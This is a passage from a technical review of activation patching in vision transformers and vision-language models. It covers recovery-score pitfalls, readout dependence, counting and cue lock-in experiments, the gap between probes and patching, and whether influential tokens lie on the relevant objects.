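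Changing the constant in the additive network from −1 to −3 gives a clean score of 2, a corrupted score of −3, and a score of −0.5 with one token intact. Restoring a no longer flips the answer, but disrupting a does, so the network now looks like the min network even though its tokens still combine by addition. The recovery and the damage are both still 0.5. Huang and Chang avoided this problem in their counting experiment by plotting the logit difference between "2" and "1" for every patched layer, in both directions, alongside the flips.

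### Encoders without a classifier

For an encoder such as DINOv2, the usual readout is a linear classifier trained on features from ordinary images. The classifier must stay fixed across the clean, corrupted and patched runs, because otherwise a change in the classifier could affect the score.

The map also depends on which tokens feed the classifier. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) notes that DINOv2's official classification head takes the class token together with the mean of all patch tokens. Replacing the patch tokens after the last layer therefore changes the prediction with that head, but has no effect with a head that uses only the class token.

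Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, show how much can depend on the readout. They set the class token to zero after every layer in three small encoders and scored each with several tasks. Classification used a linear classifier on the class token. Segmentation used one on each patch token to label parts of the picture, and correspondence matched patch tokens between two views of the same image. The changes, in percentage points, were:

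| Readout | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with registers | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | −73.1 | −67.2 | −61.9 |
| Correspondence | −15.9 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Segmentation | −37.1 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

In the models with registers, the class token is essential for classification but nearly irrelevant to the other two tasks, so a claim that a token "matters to DINOv3" is incomplete without saying which task.

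Readouts that use the same token can also give different results. Setting the registers to zero in DINOv2 lowered the classifier's score by 18.9 points, but lowered the score by only 0.6 points on the task of finding another view of the same photograph among the class-token vectors. This may be because the damage shifts the vectors of both views in a similar way and leaves them close together.

These ablations replace activations with zeros, which are an unnatural input. When Parodi and colleagues instead replaced each image's registers with those of other images, none of the three task scores in the table changed by more than about a point.

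An experimenter with no task in mind can measure how far a patch moves the output vector z from its corrupted position towards its clean one:

recovery = (z_patched − z_corrupted) · (z_clean − z_corrupted) / ‖z_clean − z_corrupted‖²

Scoring recovery directly on the vectors needs no labels, but it counts every difference between the clean and corrupted vectors, whether or not any task uses it. Suppose the two vectors differ by 3 units along a direction for stripes and by 4 along a direction for brightness. A patch that fully restores the stripes and nothing else has a recovery of (3 × 3) / (3² + 4²) = 0.36. The same patch would have a recovery of 1 if scored with a classifier that depends only on the stripes, and 0 with one that depends only on brightness.

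Parodi and colleagues found that exchanging registers between images changed DINOv2's patch features without hurting classification, correspondence or segmentation. After the exchange, the patch tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 to their original values.

### Small gaps and unstable ratios

With CLIP, the gap between the clean and corrupted outputs is often small, which makes recovery scores unstable. Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) reports that values between images and captions generally fall between about 0 and 0.4 with CLIP's ViT-B/32.

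Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.28 to "a photo of a zebra", and restoring a certain token always raises the similarity by 0.01. If the corruption lowers the similarity to 0.24, restoring the token recovers 25% of the gap. If mild blur lowers it only to 0.275, the same increase recovers 200%. If the blur instead raises it to 0.282, the gap is negative and the score is −500%.

Rescaling the cosines does not help, because a constant factor cancels in the ratio. This includes the factor of 2.5 that Hessel and colleagues use to spread their cosines over the range from 0 to 1. Rounding can also be a problem. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values around 0.28 are about 0.002 apart, so a gap of that size can be a single rounding step. It is safer to compute the final similarity in 32 bits.

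For CLIP, the equivalent of the logit difference is the image's similarity to one phrase minus its similarity to another, such as "a photo of a horse". The subtraction cancels changes that affect both similarities equally, but the two images' scores can still be close if the images are alike.

Such ratios can fall well below zero. Kumar S and colleagues report an average score of −49% for the most influential token in SmolVLM under blur. The figure comes from one run, and they draw no firm conclusion from it. A few images on which blur barely lowered the similarity, or raised it, could produce such an average.

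Recovery scores below 0 or above 1 can be correct. Take a network whose output is 6a − b, with both tokens again 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The gap is 5. Restoring a gives 6, a recovery of 1.2, because b is still 0 and subtracts nothing. Restoring b gives −1, a recovery of −0.2. Clipping these scores to the range from 0 to 1 would hide that b lowers the output.

Changing a single component might recover more of the output than restoring its clean activation does, because the new value could compensate for damage elsewhere. In the additive network, setting a to 2 recovers the full output while b is still corrupted. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* instead treats the clean activation as the best possible correction for a component, which would make that activation's recovery score an upper limit on what any correction to that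 component alone could achieve.

Results from many images need an average, and there is more than one way to take it. In this invented example, one token's effect on CLIP similarity varies over three image pairs:

| Pair | Gap | Change after restoring | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.030 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 400% |

The average of the three ratios is 157%. Dividing the average change by the average gap gives 0.054 / 0.151 = 36%. The second method weights each pair in proportion to its gap, so the third pair barely affects the result.

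Miller and colleagues found the same problem in a published analysis of GPT-2. The analysis divided one average by another and reported that its proposed circuit reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference. Averaging the percentages for individual prompts gave substantially higher values, and some prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The ratio of averages is steadier, but it can hide mismatches on individual prompts. This circuit matched the model on average but not on many single prompts, so a study should also show the spread.

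A third option is to fit a line through the individual pairs. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) does this for an encoder of galaxy data with a separately trained readout that predicts redshift, a measure of distance. It pairs galaxies that have the same redshift but differ in a property related to their apparent extent, and replaces a single attention head's output for one galaxy with its output for the other. It then fits the change in the prediction against the gap between the two galaxies' predictions. A slope of 1 means the head alone carries the whole difference, and a slope of 0 means the change does not grow with the gap.

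In the example with three pairs, a line fitted through the origin has a slope of 0.32 because this method gives even more weight to large gaps. The astronomy study also patched 320 galaxies with their own activations and got exactly the original predictions. This test takes little compute and checks that the patching code does nothing unintended.

### The cost of a full sweep

For ViT-B/16, restoring each token at each layer separately takes 197 × 12 = 2,364 patched runs per image pair, plus the clean and corrupted runs. Adding the disrupting direction doubles this to 4,728, or about 2.4 million runs for 500 pairs. Testing each of the 144 attention heads separately at each token would take 28,368 runs per pair in one direction. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes that exhaustive sweeps take a lot of compute in large models.

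Several shortcuts save time without changing the results. A patch at layer 8 cannot affect layers 1 to 7, so the program can start from their saved activations, which cuts the computation for a full sweep roughly in half. It can also process many patched runs together as a batch. If the readout uses only the class token, the 196 patches to the other tokens after the last layer cannot have any effect, so it is enough to run a few of them as a check.

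Reducing the number of runs further means giving up detail. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces and subdividing those that show an effect. Combining the 14 × 14 grid into blocks of four neighbouring tokens leaves 49 groups and the class token, which takes 600 runs per pair. This is quick, but a block can show no effect because one of its tokens supports the answer and another opposes it. A block of the min kind can also respond when none of its tokens does alone. Gradient approximations need even less compute because they estimate the effects of all the patches at once instead of measuring each one.

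## Tracing information from object tokens to the class token

Patching the same token at each layer in turn gives a curve of its effect against depth. In a classifier that uses only the class token, information about an object has to move to that token from the patch tokens where it enters, and these curves can help locate the layers where this happens. But parts of each curve follow from the design of the vision transformer and would look the same in a network with random weights.

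### Effects fixed by the architecture

At the input, the two runs differ only in the tokens of squares whose pixels changed. Replacing all of these tokens with those from the other run reproduces that run's output exactly, so their curve starts at 1. The curves for the class token and for unchanged squares start at 0, because those tokens are identical in both runs.

After the last block, only the class token can affect the output, so replacing it has the full effect and replacing patch tokens has none.

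Finding that object tokens are important at the start of the network and the class token is important at the end only confirms how the network is wired. Evidence of what the network learned can come only from the depth at which importance shifts from the object tokens to the class token, and from any effect that other tokens have in between.

The values at the end are different if the classifier averages the patch tokens instead of using the class token. They also depend on whether a patch at "layer 12" is applied before or after the last block. If it is applied before, attention can still move information from the patch tokens to the class token once more.

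### Six experiments on a counting network

Huang and Chang built their counting network from a ViT-B/32 pretrained on ImageNet and gave it ten possible answers, from 1 to 10. They generated 1,000 images, 100 for each count, and used 750 for training. The images contain black squares that fill one patch and black rectangles that fill three in a row. Every patch is either completely black or empty, so it is clear which tokens belong to an object.

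This alignment can make counting easier. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Count* (2026) points out that when every object lies in its own patch, the count equals the number of occupied patches. The rectangles prevent that shortcut here, since a square and a rectangle together occupy four patches but count as two objects. Objects in photographs also cross patch boundaries, which spreads the evidence for each one over several partly filled patches.

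Their main example is the pair described earlier, in which only the rectangle disappears. Huang and Chang patched the rectangle's position, the square's position and the class token, each in both directions. Restoring patches could change the answer from 1 to 2 and disrupting patches could change it from 2 to 1. The two directions agreed on the stage at which this happened:

| Tokens replaced | Effect before the first block | Where the answer flipped | Effect after the last block |
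|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle's position | full | early layers | none |
| Square's position | none | middle layers | none |
| Class token | none | final layers | full |

A standard ViT-B/32 classifies from the class token, so the architecture fixes the second and fourth columns. The rectangle's tokens had to matter at the start and the class token at the end. Training determined the timing, and the rectangle's tokens stopped flipping the answer well before the last layer. The result for the square is more surprising because its curve has to be zero at both ends.

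### How an unchanged square can change the count

Both images contain the same square in the same place. But in the middle layers, copying the square's token from the two-object run made the network output 2 for the image with one object, and copying it the other way made the network output 1 for the image with two.

From the first block on, attention brings information from the three tokens at the rectangle's position into the square's token. Those three tokens are black in one run and empty in the other, so the square's token begins to differ between the runs. By the middle layers, it holds information about the rest of the image as well as its own square, and the later layers use some of that information.

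The experiment does not establish what that information is. It could be the count, the presence of a rectangle, or just a larger amount of black, since all of these change when the rectangle disappears. A better test would use two images with the same count but different surroundings, for example with the rectangle in a different place. If the square's token carries only the count, swapping that token between the images should have no effect.

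It is also unclear whether the token has to belong to an object. None of the six experiments replaced a background square that was empty in both images, although such a square can also gather information through attention. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a study of how vision-language models read diagrams, includes a comparable control. It substitutes an average activation at positions where linear probes work well, then does the same at random positions.

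The information may reach the square's token directly from the rectangle's tokens, or it may go through the class token. *FlowCut* (2025) argues that the class token is a relay, because patch tokens in early layers attend mainly to their neighbours and to the class token. However, *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023) removed the attention between image tokens and the class token in several classifiers and found that the class could be identified from the image tokens as often as before. Image tokens evidently do not need the relay to represent a class. Counting may be different, and blocking each route in the counting network and repeating the swap could show whether it is.

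### Three and four objects

Huang and Chang then tried images with more objects. Here they restored tokens in a corrupted run from which one or more objects were missing:

| Clean image | Left in the corrupted image | Tokens restored | Highest count reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, two squares | Two squares | Both squares | 3, in layers 7–10 |
| Rectangle, two squares | Rectangle | Rectangle | 2, in layers 8–9 |
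| Rectangle, two squares | Rectangle | Rectangle and one square | 2 |
| Rectangle, three squares | Rectangle | Rectangle | 2, in layers 7–9 |
| Rectangle, three squares | Rectangle | Rectangle and one square | 3, in layers 7–8 |
| Rectangle, three squares | Rectangle | Rectangle and two squares | below 4 |

The first row shows the same odd result, with the count of three fully recovered by restoring the tokens of two squares that were there all along. When more than one object is missing, the recovery is only partial and temporary. In the fifth row, the answer falls from 3 to 2 in layer 9 and to 1 in the last three layers. That row is also evidence that the restored tokens carry information about objects elsewhere, because they cover only two objects and the network outputs 3.

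Huang and Chang conclude that the object tokens in the middle layers hold an inaccurate count. Partial recovery is weak evidence for this, because the patched run also contains many tokens from the corrupted image. Suppose the later layers average the counts held by different tokens, with half the weight on the rectangle's tokens. If those tokens hold exactly 3 and the rest hold 1, the average is 2, so the network would give the wrong answer even though the restored tokens held the correct count.

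In all, Huang and Chang patched 20 image pairs and found the same general pattern, but they do not report how often each kind of patch flipped the answer. They used the same trained network for all the pairs, so the exact layers may differ in another network.

*Counting Circuits* (2026) found a similar transfer inside the language model of a vision-language system, using 100 pairs of images with black dots. Patching the image tokens at layers before layer 15 changed the model's count. In later layers, their influence dropped sharply and the last token of the prompt became more influential, with its largest effect at layer 23. The model produces its answer from the last prompt token, so the information had to reach that token at some point, and the experiment showed in which layers this happened.

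### Information that is present but not used

Since a linear probe can find information that a network never uses, Huang and Chang compared probes with patching in the same network. At each layer, they trained probes to predict the count from a single token, either the class token, a random object token or a random background token. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

All the probes did poorly in the early layers. In the middle layers, accuracy on the class token rose sharply to over 90%, while accuracy on object tokens increased slowly and passed 90% only in the final layers. Patching gave almost the opposite order. Patching object tokens could flip the answer in the middle layers, where probe accuracy on them was low, but not in the final layers, where it was high. Patching the class token flipped the answer only in the final layers, even though probes could already decode it in the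 middle layers.

The architecture partly explains the mismatch for object tokens in the final layers. A transformer block applies the same weights to every token, as *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes. Training shapes the last block to put the count into the class token, and the same operations probably put it into the patch tokens as a by-product, even though the network then discards those tokens. The experiment also shows that object tokens lose their influence some layers earlier, when the class token could still attend to them.

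The network may still use the class token's contents in the middle layers despite the mismatch. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing new information into the token. Suppose the contents at layer 6 contribute 1 to the logit difference between "2" and "1" in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, and later blocks add 4 or −4. The clean total is 5 and the corrupted total is −5. Restoring the class token at layer 6 gives 1 − 4 = −3, because the patch tokens still come from the corrupted run. The answer stays "1", but the patch recovers 0.2 of the gap between the two runs. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) provides related evidence. It replaced the MLP blocks of vision transformers with more interpretable approximations and traced the final class token to contributions from many layers, whereas patch tokens depended mostly on their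 own layer.

For object tokens in the middle layers, the probe and the patch measure different things. The patch only has to change the answer from 1 to 2, while the probe has to distinguish ten counts. If a token reveals only whether the image contains one object or more than one, a probe could get every single-object image right and one in nine of the others, for an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 20%. The token would look like a poor source of information about the count, even though it holds the information needed to change the answer in the two-object example. A probe trained only to separate one object from two would be a fairer comparison.

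The probes may also underestimate what these tokens hold. Each was trained on 750 images and took a vector of 768 numbers as input, so it could easily overfit. The probes were also limited by reading a single token. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) found that probes on the image encoders of vision-language models worked better on the average of all tokens than on the last token, probably because the information needed for counting is spread over the image.

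The order in which tokens become readable also varies. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) trained probes to predict ImageNet classes from the tokens of a CLIP ViT-L/14. In the middle layers, probes on the class token were less accurate than probes on ordinary patch tokens, and they became more accurate only near the end of the network.

Still, other work supports the general warning against inferring that a model uses information just because a probe can decode it. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer of two multimodal models. Intervening on a single direction worked in one model, but in the other, neither that nor a 16-dimensional intervention had a spatially selective effect.

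### Removing a cue at successive layers

Wang and Lu studied how long an object or background in a more realistic image can be controlled from the tokens where it entered. They used two datasets in which an irrelevant cue usually predicts the class:

- Waterbirds contains cut-out birds pasted onto photographs. In training, 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds have a land background.
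- UrbanCars contains city and country cars, each with a background and an additional object. In training, each of these two cues matches the type of car 95% of the time.

For Waterbirds, they replaced the background with one of the opposite kind and left the bird unchanged. For UrbanCars, they either replaced the background or removed the additional object. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 and a convolutional network, ResNet-50, on each dataset. They kept an image pair only if the change lowered the logit of the originally predicted class by at least 0.5. About half of the candidate pairs met this threshold.

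At each layer l, they started from the original image's run and replaced the tokens under the cue with those from the cue-free run. All other tokens, including the class token, kept their original values. This is a disrupting patch, and the score is the same as the damage score defined earlier. Wang and Lu call it withdrawability:

W_l = (z_original − z_patched,l) / (z_original − z_cue-free)

Here z is the logit of the class predicted for the original image. If removing the water lowers the "waterbird" logit from 6 to 2, and replacing the background tokens after block 4 lowers it from 6 to 2.5, withdrawability is (6 − 2.5) / (6 − 2) = 0.875. If the same replacement after block 9 lowers the logit only to 5.5, withdrawability is (6 − 5.5) / (6 − 2) = 0.125.

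A separate measure, locality, describes where the two runs differ:

L_l = Σ_{u in cue} ‖h⁺_l(u) − h⁻_l(u)‖ / Σ_{all u} ‖h⁺_l(u) − h⁻_l(u)‖

The vectors h⁺ and h⁻ are a token's values in the original and cue-free runs, and u indexes the tokens. Locality is 0.6 if tokens under the cue account for 60% of the summed differences. Computing it involves no patching, so it does not measure whether a difference affects the output.

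Wang and Lu say that a cue has "locked in" when withdrawability is at most 0.2 for three layers in a row, and they take the first of those layers as the onset. Depth runs from 0 at the input to 1 after the last block.

| Dataset | Model | Pairs with lock-in | Median onset (middle half of pairs) | Locality fell first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 0.57 (0.50–0.65) | 88.5% |
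| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 (0.54–0.69) | 84.7% |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 0.62 (0.54–0.71) | 82.9% |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 (0.57–0.75) | 79.6% |

In the ViT, the median onset is around block 7 of 12 for Waterbirds and between blocks 7 and 8 for UrbanCars. The last column covers pairs in which both measures declined. It gives the share in which locality fell to half its starting value or less, for at least two layers, before lock-in began. So the difference between the runs typically spreads to other tokens while replacing the original tokens still works.

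Wang and Lu describe lock-in as a cue's influence continuing after the cue has gone. But removing the cue from the image does change the output, and they included only pairs for which it did. Replacing the cue's tokens in later layers fails because other tokens have already received the information. The experiment never replaced the class token, so it does not show whether the information has moved there or into the tokens of the bird or car. In the counting network, another object's token carried it for a while. Replacing the class token together with the cue's tokens would help distinguish these possibilities.

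The locality result for Waterbirds is harder to explain. If the background covers 80% of an image, it accounts for about 157 of the 197 tokens. For locality to fall from 1 to 0.5, the other 40 tokens must differ between the runs by about four times as much, on average, as the background tokens, whose pixels were replaced. A few tokens with very large values could cause this, because the formula adds up raw lengths.

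### What lock-in means for each readout

If the ViT classifies from its class token, withdrawability must be 0 after block 12, so a pair counts as locked in if withdrawability is also at most 0.2 after blocks 10 and 11. The ViT's high rates of lock-in would therefore be less remarkable than they look. The onset near block 7 would still be informative, because the class token could attend to the cue's tokens in five more blocks.

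Wang and Lu do not say which tokens their ViT uses for classification, and their numbers do not quite fit a class-token readout. They report that withdrawability stayed above 0.2 at every layer for an average of 6.8% of pairs across the four combinations of dataset and model. In the two ResNet combinations, only 9.2% and 13.8% of pairs had no lock-in. Even if all of these pairs stayed above 0.2, they would contribute only (9.2 + 13.8) / 4 = 5.75 points to the average. The other 1.05 points must come from the two ViT combinations, so about 2% of ViT pairs stayed above 0.2 even after block 12, which is impossible if only the class token feeds the classifier.

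Either the ViT has a different readout or the counts are wrong. If the ViT averages its patch tokens, withdrawability need not fall, and lock-in on Waterbirds would be a striking result, because the few tokens on the bird would have to carry most of the background's effect even after the experimenters had replaced all the background tokens.

ResNet-50 has no class token. In its standard form, it averages the final feature map over all positions and applies a linear classifier, so every position still directly affects the output at the last layer. Withdrawability at that layer is exactly the replaced positions' share of the change in the logit. The lock-in that Wang and Lu found in 86% to 91% of ResNet pairs can't result from discarding patch tokens, so it is better evidence that the information spreads.

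### How firm the onset is

The onset depends on the chosen threshold. Averaged over both datasets and both models, it is 0.69 with a threshold of 0.1, 0.62 with 0.2, and 0.56 with 0.3. These shifts are larger than the difference between Waterbirds and UrbanCars in either model, so the onset is better seen as a point on a declining curve than as a sudden event. Replacing a wider area around the cue also makes the onset later.

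The choice of replacement background matters less. When Wang and Lu compared backgrounds of the opposite kind with backgrounds chosen at random, the onsets for 2,312 image pairs had a rank correlation of 0.79. The median difference was 0.11, or a little over one ViT block. Swapping in another background of the same kind did not reproduce the pattern, which suggests that the editing itself did not cause it.

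Wang and Lu also trained a module to reconstruct cue-free tokens from the rest of the image, so that a classifier could be corrected without a second image. For the ViT on Waterbirds, the best layer for this correction came before lock-in in 91.0% of cases. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background was 95.0% with the best layer before lock-in and 86.4% with the best layer after it. Wang and Lu present this as independent support for the boundary. The result shows that the boundary has practical consequences, but the module changes the same tokens as the original patch, so whatever prevents the patch from working late in the network, including a class-token readout, will also hinder the module.

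### Erasing a cue without removing its effect

Wang and Lu's comparison with concept erasure again concerns the difference between reading information and using it. Concept erasure changes activations so that a linear probe can no longer recover a chosen property. They applied one such method, LEACE, to the tokens under the cue, then measured how well a probe could identify the cue near the output and how far the prediction still was from the cue-free one. They scaled this distance so that the original prediction scores 1 and the cue-free prediction scores 0.

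| Intervention at one fixed layer | Probe accuracy (chance is 50%) | Remaining distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 1.00 |
| LEACE | 50.9% | 0.28 |
| Tokens from the cue-free run | 55.2% | 0.19 |

LEACE reduced the probe's accuracy almost to chance. Swapping in the cue-free tokens left the probe slightly more accurate than LEACE did, but brought the prediction closer to its target. Wang and Lu infer that information can still influence a prediction after a linear probe can no longer detect it. That is plausible, since the network can use information in nonlinear ways. But the remaining distance of 0.28 also includes any damage that erasure does to useful features, so the cue may not account for all of it.

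Conversely, a cue may often remain readable at a place that has little control over the output. *Representation Is Not Reliance* traced localised shortcut patterns through most layers of a vision model. The patterns weakened only in the final stage, where the model pools spatial detail before classifying.

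## Whether an influential token marks an influential image region

Researchers often show patching results as a heatmap over the picture, colouring each square by the effect of restoring its token. The bright squares appear to mark the parts of the image the model relied on. This reading is correct for tokens restored before the first attention block, because restoring one is the same as pasting the clean pixels of its square into the corrupted image.

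After a few blocks, a token's grid position still identifies the token but is a poor guide to where its information came from, because attention has added information from other squares. Restoring the token restores that information too. This is how restoring a black square's token in Huang and Chang's counting network could change the count, although the square's pixels were the same in both images.

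Models differ in how much information a token retains about its own location. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to predict a token's grid position from its final vector. After setting aside the 2% of tokens with the largest norms (vector lengths), they found that the classifiers were right for 45% of the remaining tokens in the largest DINOv2 model but only 7% in OpenCLIP-B, an open reproduction of CLIP, even though DINOv2's finer grid had more positions to choose from. They attribute DINOv2's higher accuracy to its training task of predicting hidden patches, which favors keeping local information in each token.

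### A weak correlation in CLIP

Kumar S and colleagues tested directly whether influential tokens lie on the relevant object. Each of their 100 samples combined an image, a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt", and a box around the person or thing described. For each token they restored in CLIP, they compared the recovery score with how much the token overlapped the box, measured as intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the area shared by the token's square and the box, divided by the total area the two cover.

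The correlation between recovery and overlap was 0.062, so overlap accounted for about 0.4% of the variance in recovery. The correlation within each layer rose slightly towards the end of the encoder but stayed weak throughout.

The results were similar for six larger vision-language models, using diffusion and blur as the corruptions:

| Model | Correlation under diffusion | Correlation under blur |
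|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.091 | 0.029 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.042 | −0.022 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.051 | 0.046 |
| InternVL | 0.040 | 0.012 |
| SmolVLM | 0.001 | −0.002 |

The figures average ten runs for the first four models and six for InternVL, while SmolVLM had a single run. Some individual tokens had large effects in these models, so the low correlations are not due to a lack of influential tokens. Kumar S and colleagues conclude that a token can be causally important without lying in the region the phrase describes.

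### What the overlap score measures

IoU works well for comparing two boxes of similar size, but a token's square is usually much smaller than the object. If a fraction f of the square lies inside a box with the area of n image patches, then

IoU = f / (n + 1 − f)

For a token wholly inside the box, f is 1 and the score is 1/n. The highest possible score is therefore 0.05 for a box of 20 patches and 0.01 for a box of 100.

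This undermines the study's main example, a token with a recovery of 0.718 but an overlap of only 0.049. A token would have this overlap if it were wholly inside a box of slightly more than 20 patches, or half inside a box of about 10, so we can't tell from the score alone whether it missed the target. Several other highly ranked tokens had an overlap of 0 and were therefore outside the box.

The correlation is less sensitive to this problem within a single image, where all tokens wholly inside the box have the same score. But if tokens from different images are pooled, an inside token scores 0.25 for a box of 4 patches and 0.01 for a box of 100, which is barely different from the score of a token outside the box. Kumar S and colleagues do not say whether they pooled the tokens or averaged the correlations of individual images.

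The correlation between a token's influence and its being inside the target box can be low even when all the influence comes from inside the box. Suppose an image has 196 patch tokens, 20 of them inside the box, and a single inside token has all the influence. The correlation is only 0.21, because the other 19 inside tokens have no effect. If the box contains 80 tokens, it falls to 0.09. A correlation of 0.062 is therefore compatible with an encoder whose most influential tokens are nearly always on the object.

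Another of their measurements provides weak evidence of some localisation. For each model, Kumar S and colleagues compared the most influential tokens with those that had the greatest overlap with a box. In LLaVA-1.5 under diffusion, the two lists shared 2.0 tokens on average. The reported ratios of shared to total tokens imply lists of ten, and two random lists of ten from 576 tokens would share 0.17 on average. The excess could partly reflect how the program orders ties, since all tokens wholly inside a box have the same overlap. In InternVL, the lists shared only 0.08 tokens.

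A more direct test would be to record whether the most influential token in each image lies inside the box, then compare the hit rate with the share of the grid that the boxes cover. If the boxes cover 30% of the grid on average, a hit rate of 30% means location made no difference, while 75% would show a strong preference for the target. Varying the boundary would also help. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning in vision-language models, shrinks and expands object masks by one token and replaces equal numbers of random tokens as a control.

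This would show whether the influential positions are on the target, but not whether their information came from there. A token on the lady's shirt may carry information about the street behind her, and vice versa. CLIP may also use parts of the image outside the box, since a second person in blue could raise the similarity to the phrase too.

### Inserting activations into a blank image

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, use patching to produce heatmaps and then test them by changing pixels. Their method, CAAP, works as follows:

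1. Run the classifier on the photograph and on a blank white image, and save both sets of activations.
2. Choose an image patch and its eight neighbours. In the blank run, replace these nine tokens with those from the photograph, at every layer from the first to two thirds of the way through the network (layer 16 of 24).
3. Recompute the class token at every layer, so that it can attend to the nine inserted tokens. Update the inserted tokens themselves only in the remaining layers, and keep all other patch tokens at their blank values.
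4. Use the resulting probability of the photograph's class as the score of the central patch, then repeat for every patch.

This is a restoring patch that covers more layers and more of the image than the single-token patches in CLIP. It also prevents the inserted information from reaching the class token through the other patch tokens.

Izadi and colleagues evaluated the maps on 500 ImageNet photographs. In the deletion test, they replaced the pixels of the highest-scoring patches first and tracked how the class score fell. In the insertion test, they started from a blurred image and revealed those patches first. Each test gives the area under a curve, and a good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. The table shows the first minus the second:

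| Encoder | CAAP | Best of ten established methods | Inserting pixels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 30.75 | 22.79 | 13.88 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 41.52 | 30.97 | 31.47 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 36.98 | 28.51 | 29.62 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.28 | 35.77 | 31.17 |

CAAP did best on three of the four encoders. On DeiT3, a supervised model with a newer training recipe, it did worse than Libra IxG+, which uses corrected gradients. CAAP's deletion score on DeiT3 was better (31.56 against 33.72), but its insertion score was clearly worse (64.84 against 69.49).

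The last column shows results for a simpler method that pastes the pixels of the nine squares into the blank image without patching any activations. Its figures are the published insertion scores minus the published deletion scores. The differences printed in the paper are lower (10.63, 14.93, 19.59 and 22.16) and do not match those scores. With the corrected figures, patching activations still scores higher than pasting pixels on every encoder, but by only about 2 points on DeiT3 and 7 on DINOv2.

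Izadi and colleagues also report results on the pointing game, the share of images whose highest-scoring pixel falls on the annotated object. CAAP scored 73.4% on ViT-L, 74.2% on CLIP-L and 82.8% on DeiT3-L, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points. On DINOv2-L it scored 41.4%, compared with 52.3% for pasting pixels, but the standard errors there are over 4 points, so this difference is suggestive at most. The 41.4% score does show that a map can do well on deletion and insertion while its peak often lies off the object.

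Inserting a single token without its neighbours gave the worst maps. Stopping at an intermediate layer worked better than continuing to the end, which fits the loss of local control that Wang and Lu found in later layers. Izadi and colleagues measured attention in the same models and found that tokens on an object attended more to other tokens on that object than to tokens elsewhere, and that this difference was largest in the middle layers. They infer that the middle layers group evidence from the same object and that later layers mix in the background. A separate objection to the method is that the blank run is an unusual state for the network.

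### How both results can hold

The high pointing scores are compatible with the low correlation in CLIP because the pointing game uses only the peak of each map, whereas the correlation uses every token, including the many inside a large object that have little influence. The invented example showed that the peak can lie on the target every time while the correlation stays below 0.1.

The interventions also differ. CAAP restores a neighbourhood of tokens in all the early and middle layers, including those where a token still mostly reflects its own square of the image. Kumar S and colleagues restored one token at one layer, which may recover little if the evidence is spread over several tokens. The restored token could also influence the output through any other patch token. Small gaps in CLIP similarity may have produced extreme recovery scores that obscure a correlation.

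The tasks also differ. An ImageNet photograph usually has one main subject, and its surroundings rarely change the correct label. A phrase about a lady in a blue shirt refers to one person in a scene that may be crowded, and noise over the whole picture damages both her and her surroundings.

When Izadi and colleagues ran the deletion test, removing the pixels under the highest-scoring patches made the class score fall quickly, so the positions they found were on average also places where the pixels mattered. Nobody has run this test on the influential tokens in the CLIP study. If deleting the pixels under those tokens had little effect, that would be much stronger evidence than the correlation provides that a token can be influential without marking an influential image region.

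Experiments that replace groups of tokens also suggest that location still matters at the end of the encoder. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) replaced an object's tokens with an average token before they entered the language model, and found that this significantly impaired the model's ability to identify the object. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared replacing object tokens with replacing equal numbers of tokens chosen at random or by a gradient method. Replacing the object tokens did the most damage in all three models tested. The object's positions therefore hold information that the language model does not get equally well from elsewhere, but these experiments cannot show that any single token matters because they replaced whole groups.

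### Background tokens with information about the whole image

Some patch tokens lose most of the information about the image patch they represent. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reported bright specks on empty background in the attention maps of several encoders. In the largest DINOv2 model, the paper traced these specks to tokens with roughly ten times the usual norm, which made up 2.37% of all tokens. These tokens became distinct around layer 15 of 40 and formed on patches that looked much like their neighbours, such as plain background.

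Linear probes recovered less local information from the outliers than from ordinary tokens. They identified an outlier's position correctly 22.8% of the time, compared with 41.7% for ordinary tokens, and reconstructed its pixels less accurately. But the outliers were much better for classifying the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, a probe on one outlier reached 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary token and 87.3% for the class token. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the model detects squares with redundant content and reuses their tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

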